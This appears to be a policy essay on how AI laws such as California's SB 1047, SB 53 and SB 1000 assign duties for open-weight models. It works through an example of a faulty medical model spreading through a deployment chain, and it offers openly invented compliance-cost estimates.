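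On day 1, a pharmacist notices the error in a letter. Her hospital stops using the tool for prescriptions, checks its recent letters and informs the firm. Only the hospital could have taken these steps, because nobody else has the patients' records.

By day 3, the firm has reproduced the error. It also runs the laboratory's original weights, finds the same fault and tells the laboratory. The host displays a warning to all 300 hospitals at the firm's request. On day 6, the laboratory posts its own warning and alerts every host it knows of. The cloud company searches its catalogue and finds two more products built on the same weights, whose makers did not know about the fault.

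The laboratory publishes corrected weights on day 20, and the firm repeats its fine-tuning on them and tests the result. On day 34, the host installs the new version for its 300 hospitals. Of the 100 hospitals with their own copies, the 75 that had given the firm an address for safety notices update over the next month, while the other 25 keep sending letters with the wrong doses.

The laboratory, the firm and the host have no way to reach those 25. A health regulator could reach them by requiring each hospital to record which models it runs, know which original model each one comes from, and follow warnings about them. This duty has to fall on the deployer because no one further up the chain knows the copy exists.

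The rest of the chain worked only because everyone in it was conscientious. SB 53 would not have required a report, because the laboratory's model is far too small and a wrong dose is not a critical safety incident. The AI Act would not have required the firm to tell the laboratory on day 3, but a rule like the Cyber Resilience Act's on faulty components would have. Hosts would need a duty to record the origin of the models they offer, because without those records the two other products would have been hard to find.

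Some duties cannot be performed by anyone. If a criminal runs a modified model at home, no host can suspend his access, and he will not report his own misuse. If an anonymous modifier publishes a dangerous version, a host can delete it from its site but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The police can still investigate the crime, but no rule about AI developers will stop the model from running.

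### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

The duty that seems least compatible with open release appeared in California's vetoed 2024 bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the California Legislature. Read alone, this seems to require a remote off switch in every copy, which no open-weight developer could provide.

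The bill required much less. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the copies and derivatives that the developer itself controlled, so an open-source developer could have complied by being able to turn off its own servers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

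But turning off those servers would have left everyone else's copies running. A company that had fine-tuned one of those copies cheaply enough to stay below the bill's thresholds would have had no duties under the bill, so nobody would have been responsible for shutting down that version. The drafters were right not to require developers to shut down copies they couldn't control, but they could have required hosts to remove any model the state had found dangerous. That would have dealt with the copies that are easiest to reach.

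IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that the open-source groups Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI also found the bill's definitions vague and expected its compute thresholds to become obsolete. It describes another objection, that the bill would require developers to assure the state that nobody would use their products in certain ways. This was a better argument than the one about shutdown, because an open developer can test what its model can do but cannot guarantee how other people will use it.

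### The corrections of 2026

California legislators changed two bills in 2026 that originally included duties open-source developers could not perform. One bill was about operating systems and the other was about labels on AI-generated content.

A 2025 law required operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Slater explains that this suits Windows or an iPhone, but many versions of Linux have no central accounts, and volunteers maintain some of them. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to an operating system. AB 1856 excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it. The governor signed the bill on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Suite Of Bills Advancing Child Online-safety Push* (2026).

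This exemption solves the volunteers' problem but may be too broad, because it depends on the licence rather than on whether the distributor has accounts. A large company could publish its operating system under an open licence, keep an account for every customer and still argue that it was exempt. EFF, a digital rights group that welcomed the change, says it is unclear how the law applies when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product. An AI law with the same wording would excuse Alibaba from duties it could easily perform.

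The second correction is a better model. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to embed a hidden label in their output that records, among other things, which system made it and when. The 2024 text required a developer that knew a licensee had disabled the label to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system. An analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 1000*, the bill to amend the act, shows that an early version would have cut the deadline to 48 hours.

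Microsoft-owned GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs jointly objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer could not both use one and obey the law. They suggested that developers instead use the documentation to tell users about their legal responsibilities.

Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how such licences work, and that the AI systems in question were not free software anyway. He has a point about licences, since the widely used GNU General Public License ends automatically for people who break its terms. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, also defended termination, warning that if licensees could remove labels without consequences, the public would learn that labels were unreliable. But even a valid termination does not stop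 the licensee's copy of the system from running. It gives the developer a legal claim against the licensee, which a volunteer is unlikely to pursue.

The June version of the bill limited the duty to licensees whom the developer could identify, and stated that developers did not have to monitor or investigate anyone, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). TechNet, an industry group, still complained that developers would have to police their users. The final law, in force since 30 September, goes further to meet this objection. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the steps:

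1. The developer tells licensees about their obligations when it licenses the system.
2. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the law, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back.
4. If the licensee does not report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer informs the state's attorney general.

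A developer that receives proof about a named company can meet all its legal duties by sending two messages. The company must act within seven days of the developer's discovery, and a public official is responsible for enforcement and can sue. If the proof concerns an anonymous user, the developer has nobody to notify and no duty to search.

Besides lightening one of the duties, SB 1000 removed the condition that a system have more than one million monthly users. The law now covers far more developers, including individuals who publish small image models.

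The label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but anyone who has an open model's weights and code may be able to take out the part that adds it. The requirement applies only as far as it is technically feasible. Courts may decide that this excuses open developers from making the label permanent, or that they must do more than most of them can. From January 2027, according to TechInformed, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer systems that leave out the labels, and they can at least delete such models from their own sites.

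Slater draws the lesson that these changes needed people who understood both the technology and how laws are drafted. Microsoft can pay for such people, but a laboratory that makes software for hospitals probably cannot, and the next bill may contain a duty that only a laboratory like that would recognise as impossible.

### What the duties cost

There appear to be no published figures for what any of these duties costs an open-weight developer, but invented budgets can show how the burden varies with size. Suppose a compliance specialist costs $250,000 a year. The laboratory, which spends $50 million a year on research, employs two specialists and pays $300,000 to test its one yearly release and $200,000 for an audit. The total is $1 million, or 2% of its research spending. The open-weight company from the earlier example, which spends $1.5 billion, employs ten specialists and pays $1 million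 to test each of its four releases and $1 million for its audit. Its total is $7.5 million, or 0.5%.

Actual costs could be several times higher or lower, but the smaller developer would probably still pay proportionally more, because writing a framework or answering reports takes a minimum amount of work. High thresholds limit the problem. Under SB 1047's $100 million cost condition, $1 million of testing would have added less than 1% to the cost of training any covered model.

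Legislators can also make duties easier to meet without weakening them. SB 53 lets a developer include the required facts in the technical document it already publishes with a model, and SB 1000 lets a developer direct users to another party's label-checking tool instead of building its own. This flexibility matters for SB 1000 because the bill has no size threshold and so covers small developers too. TechInformed, describing the act before the amendment, gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. At that rate, a 30-day violation would cost $150,000, which Microsoft could easily pay but which would ruin most people who publish a model as a hobby.

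For a non-profit, the most expensive duty may be correcting its model, because the work continues after the grant that paid for the model has run out. Two engineers at $250,000 a year each would cost the laboratory $2.5 million over five years. Software companies limit this expense by announcing when they will stop repairing a product. An AI law could let a small developer do the same if the developer gave hospitals enough notice to replace the model or find someone else to maintain it.
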